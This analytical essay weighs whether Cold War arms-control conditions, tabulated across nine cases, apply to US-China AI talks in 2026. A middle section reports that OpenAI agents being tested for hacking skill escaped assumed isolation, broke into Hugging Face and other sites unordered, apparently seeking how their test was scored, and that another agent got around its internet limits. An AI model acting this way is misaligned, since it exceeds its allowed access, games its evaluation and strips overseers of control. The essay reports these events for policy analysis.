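Six conditions recur in the cases. The first, that both leaders were afraid at the same time, is the only one a crisis directly affects. In addition, negotiators already had a draft, each side could check the other's compliance from outside its territory, and the leaders had a working channel to each other. The leaders also either compensated their domestic opponents or did not need their support, and no outside country could undo the deal.

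The ratings below are rough. The last column runs from the first agreement signed in each window to the last, so agreements from the same window have the same figure.

| Case | Shared fear | Draft ready | Checkable from outside | Working channel | Opponents compensated | Outsiders unable to undo it | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No need | Yes | 12 months |
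| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 months |
| NPT, 1968 | No | Yes | No; inspectors | Yes | Little need | Partly | 17 months |
| SALT I, 1972 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly 8 years |
| Alert of October 1973, no agreement | Weak | No | Nothing to check | Yes | Nothing to sell | No | None |
| SALT II, 1979, never in force | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Not enough | Yes | Nearly 8 years |
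| War scare of 1983, no agreement | Not at the same time | Yes | No | Broken off | No | Yes | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Yes | No; inspectors | Yes | Overruled in Moscow | Yes | 5 years |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Yes, of lost weapons | Partly | No | Yes | Overruled in Washington | Yes | 5 years |

All seven agreements in the table came after the parties had a working channel and at least part of a draft, but only three came after a fear that both leaders shared. That proportion would be even lower if the table included START I and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

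The Berlin crisis of 1961 does not fit this list well. Officials in Washington were frightened and already had the hotline proposal, but they did not act on it. The conditions made agreements easier, but someone still had to decide that the matter was urgent.

The Cuban missile crisis and the 1991 Moscow coup pushed leaders to choose from proposals that their officials had already worked out. After the missile crisis, Washington stopped tying the hotline to a plan for general disarmament. After the coup, Bush overrode the Pentagon officials who wanted to keep nuclear artillery.

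The crises did not settle the dispute over inspectors or change what each military thought it needed. The agreements that quickly followed required few sacrifices, and none took away weapons that American generals badly wanted to keep. Limits on the main arsenals had other causes, mainly rough parity in 1972 and Gorbachev's choices in 1987.

Only one of the four windows for arms control opened partly because of a US-Soviet crisis, and it was the shortest, though with so few cases that may be chance. Khrushchev's fall and the bombing of North Vietnam closed the first window, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia closed the second. The third closed when the invasion of Afghanistan ended the bargaining over SALT II, and the fourth when the Soviet Union dissolved. None closed mainly because leaders had stopped being afraid. A government that hoped to use the window after a crisis would have had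 about a year, and could not have known which unrelated event would end it.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had been testing the agents' hacking skills and believed it had isolated them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored.

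Nobody had ordered the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI later acknowledged its agents had also hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

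The first responses came from companies. OpenAI suspended part of its model training for two weeks in August. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved a model planned for October.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing. It covers no Chinese company, so it could not reassure the United States and China about each other. The 1964 cuts in the production of bomb material also rested on promises, but the American and Soviet governments both made them.

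### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had met in Washington a few days earlier. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what kind of notice each side would give the other.

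The 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and the circuits, though it did not define an emergency either. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether an incident, for the AI channel's purposes, means a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and who sits at each end.

The White House also limited where the talks could lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology.

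In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the US lead on China, said he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

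Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that humans must always control AI. China's summary of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own summary when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

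In September the White House said the two countries had agreed on a channel. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they had agreed "in principle to explore" a system for notifying each other of serious incidents, with its scope and operation still unclear. The weaker wording does not yet mean failure. The hotline took more than eight months to go from the American paper of December 1962 to the first working circuit, and the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

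### Whether the incidents caused the channel

The two governments were discussing AI before the July attack. On 14 May 2026, during an earlier summit in Beijing, Bessent announced a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) connects those talks with alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Mythos had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems.

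So a scare came before the talks, but it was milder than July's and concerned what people might do with a model. Bessent gave another reason for the talks. Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*, quotes him as saying they were possible "because we are in the lead" and would not be happening if China were as far ahead.

Later, at talks with Chinese officials just before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan. A protocol against terrorists does not need an alert system, but one helps when an AI system does damage across a border and the other government wonders who is responsible. Something close to this happened between two companies in July.

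The timing suggests that the incidents influenced the proposal, but the people who made it have not credited them. Bessent has instead talked about shared risks and American leadership. The two leaders also needed results to announce at each of the four summits planned for 2026, and a channel with no definitions is easy to produce. The dialogue would probably exist without the July attack, but the channel might not exist or might have come later. In that limited respect, the channel resembles the hotline.

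### The six conditions applied to AI

Trump and Xi do not fear AI the way Kennedy and Khrushchev feared nuclear war. UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026), citing AFP, reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi is more cautious. But neither government wants to slow down. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the Chinese foreign ministry answered American companies' calls for a slower pace by warning against "fear-mongering". The Trump administration had already rejected those calls because of the race with China.

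American officials seem to fear China's progress in AI more than AI itself. In June Bessent called the prospect of China getting ahead the "biggest risk" (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Nuclear war would have destroyed both superpowers, so neither could escape that danger by getting ahead. Officials who think winning the AI race would make them safe have less reason to bargain.

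A scare might therefore speed up the race. The confrontations over the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s helped persuade Mao to build a bomb, and the Cuban crisis probably strengthened the Soviet case for catching up. A government that learns that a few hundred agents can break into a well-known technology company may want better agents of its own. Still, racing did not rule out agreement in the Cold War, when the superpowers signed the test ban and went on building missiles.

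The nuclear record only partly supports Bessent's view that America's lead makes the talks possible. A country that is ahead risks less by talking, and Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway. But the Soviet Union, which had been behind, accepted a missile freeze only after it had caught up. China would have the same reason to refuse a limit on the most capable models. An alert channel would avoid this problem because both countries could continue developing AI.

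When Khrushchev accepted a limited test ban in July 1963, a draft had been ready since the previous August. Washington and Beijing have announced a channel and a dialogue on AI, but neither has proposed a draft that would limit what either country builds. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK institute Chatham House, recommends preparing treaty texts in advance, in separate parts that governments could adopt one at a time, with agreed "red lines" on unacceptable risks. The American working paper of December 1962 succeeded in much the same way, by listing measures that governments could adopt separately.

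Drafting an agreement also forces negotiators to identify their disagreements. American and Soviet officials took years to learn that the number of inspections was only part of their dispute. American and Chinese officials have not publicly begun drafting an agreement on AI.

**Checking compliance from outside.** Satellites could help check compliance with nuclear agreements by photographing missile silos. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy to another building without outsiders noticing, and even the company that trained it may not know exactly what it can do. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to a model's training or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

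Negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when satellites could not see warheads, so they limited launchers instead. The closest equivalent in AI would be the specialised chips that train and run the largest models, and the data centres that house them. These are physical, expensive and few enough to track, at least in part. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to invest in methods of supervising them.

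The chip dispute that overshadowed the Shenzhen meeting shows how such counts could be wrong. On 16 November the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips over the internet in data centres outside China. A missile silo in Siberia plainly belonged to the Soviet Union, but anyone may be using a chip in a third country. American authorities also suspect that chips are being smuggled.

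Satellites would also miss an event like the one that caused alarm in July, when several hundred copies of an OpenAI model attacked a company while OpenAI thought they were in a closed test. A limit on the number of chips would not have prevented the attack, and inspectors would have needed access to OpenAI's systems at the time to detect it.

The United States and China have a working channel, but it depends largely on their two presidents. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and are on good terms, and Bessent meets Vice Premier He Lifeng regularly. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The contact between Kennedy and Khrushchev also depended on two men, and neither was in power two years after the Cuban crisis. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that summits become valuable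 when they build institutions, so that presidents don't have to settle every dispute themselves.

Even a finished channel would have a weakness the hotline did not. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. An American official could truthfully report that the agents had acted without orders, but Chinese officials might reasonably doubt it. Washington faced a similar uncertainty in 1962, when it could not tell whether Moscow had ordered the attack on its U-2 over Cuba.

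The official would first have to know what had happened. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. In July OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to trace the attack to its own agents. The hotline carried Kosygin's 1967 ultimatum to Johnson in minutes, which was possible because Kosygin controlled the forces he was threatening to use. Without domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to their government quickly, the two governments could exchange only guesses over an AI channel.

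Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 test ban by promising to continue underground tests and maintain modern laboratories. Private companies own the leading American AI systems, so a president who wanted limits would have to deal with firms that have invested enormous sums in the technology. Some of those firms are less hostile to limits than the generals were. Curi and Caputo report that AI chief executives have been calling for the United States and China to coordinate on safety standards. Companies may favour rules that suit them or bind their rivals, and they risk little by calling for them publicly. Even so, the White House has been more reluctant to limit AI than some of the executives it would restrain.

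Trump told reporters in September that he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The chip restrictions could help him win over officials who share that concern, because they protect the lead while he talks to Beijing. The safeguards of 1963 similarly let the laboratories keep working while the test ban took effect. But those safeguards required nothing of Moscow, while the chip restrictions hurt China directly, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after they came out.

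Trump's party also lost ground in the November midterm elections. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington, the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to improved relations. Unlike a channel, a treaty would need the Senate's approval, which takes 67 votes. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

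Wilkinson and colleagues put the United States and China far ahead of everyone else in AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the field at first. France and China stayed outside the 1963 test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, but the other powers did not resume atmospheric tests, because a few foreign tests did not threaten the superpowers.

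Outsiders are harder to ignore with AI than with nuclear weapons. Some companies in both countries publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall once others have copied them. The American side said in September that the talks would cover these as well as closed models. A nuclear programme needed factories that only a state could afford, but a criminal group might need only a downloaded model and rented computers. That danger might also help the two governments agree, since neither wants such groups to have these tools. Their cooperation on the NPT survived bad relations for the same reason.

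On present evidence, AI meets the fourth condition in part and the sixth for a time, but there is no draft agreement and no way to check compliance. A crisis could create fear and make opponents give way, but it could not by itself produce a draft or a way to check compliance.

### Whether a crisis would break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues think an AI crisis might lead to agreements. They argue that cooperation on AI has failed because the main players gain more from competing, so better summits and clearer principles will not fix it. A severe shock, such as a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or loss of control over an AI system, could change those incentives. It would leave less time for decisions and weaken the officials and companies who can normally block them.

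The paper relies on several precedents outside arms control. The Chernobyl accident led to rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 led to stricter rules for banks and a new international board to watch over them. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened their cyber agencies. The paper treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning because the international response was disjointed.

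They write that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and that responses to them work best when institutions, experts and monitoring equipment already exist. The nuclear cases support this. Bush could act within weeks of the Moscow coup because he already had a study in hand and could telephone a counterpart he trusted.

The nuclear cases give less support to the broader claim that lasting international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. The NPT and the SALT agreements followed years of calculation, and no disaster forced them. The best precedents for that claim also concern accidents and banks, where governments wanted the same outcome and did not fear that a rival would gain by hiding something. Military uses of AI look more like missiles, where crises achieved little. A shared warning system for AI accidents would be closer to the Chernobyl conventions, which governments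 completed in five months.

An AI crisis could lead to a treaty even if it left no time to negotiate one. Kennedy and Khrushchev's governments did not negotiate the hotline or the test ban during the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but concluded both the following summer. An AI system attacking a power grid might allow only hours to respond. That speed would make an existing communication channel more valuable, but it would matter less for a treaty negotiated afterwards.

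Agreements may work less well for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, for two reasons. Khrushchev could order his ships to turn round, but an AI system that had escaped its owners' control might not stop when the two governments reached an understanding. AI also changes faster. Nuclear weapons changed little in the nine months between the Cuban missile crisis and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, whereas AI companies may release several generations of models in that time, so a treaty written after one incident could limit systems that nobody uses any more. Negotiators could write in regular reviews, much as they limited the SALT I freeze to five years to allow for a better agreement, but both sides would have to consent again at each review.

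The harm from AI may also never come as a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks such as dependence on a few suppliers. Only the first two are likely to cause a sudden crisis. Lost jobs, growing dependence and rising fraud would affect many people over many years, so leaders would not discover them all at once, the way Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba from spy plane photographs.

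Radioactive fallout was diffuse too, yet public alarm about it helped bring about the test ban. Parents could picture the harm to their own children, and governments could detect from abroad whether a country had stopped testing. Even so, the treaty came nine years after the Bravo explosion.
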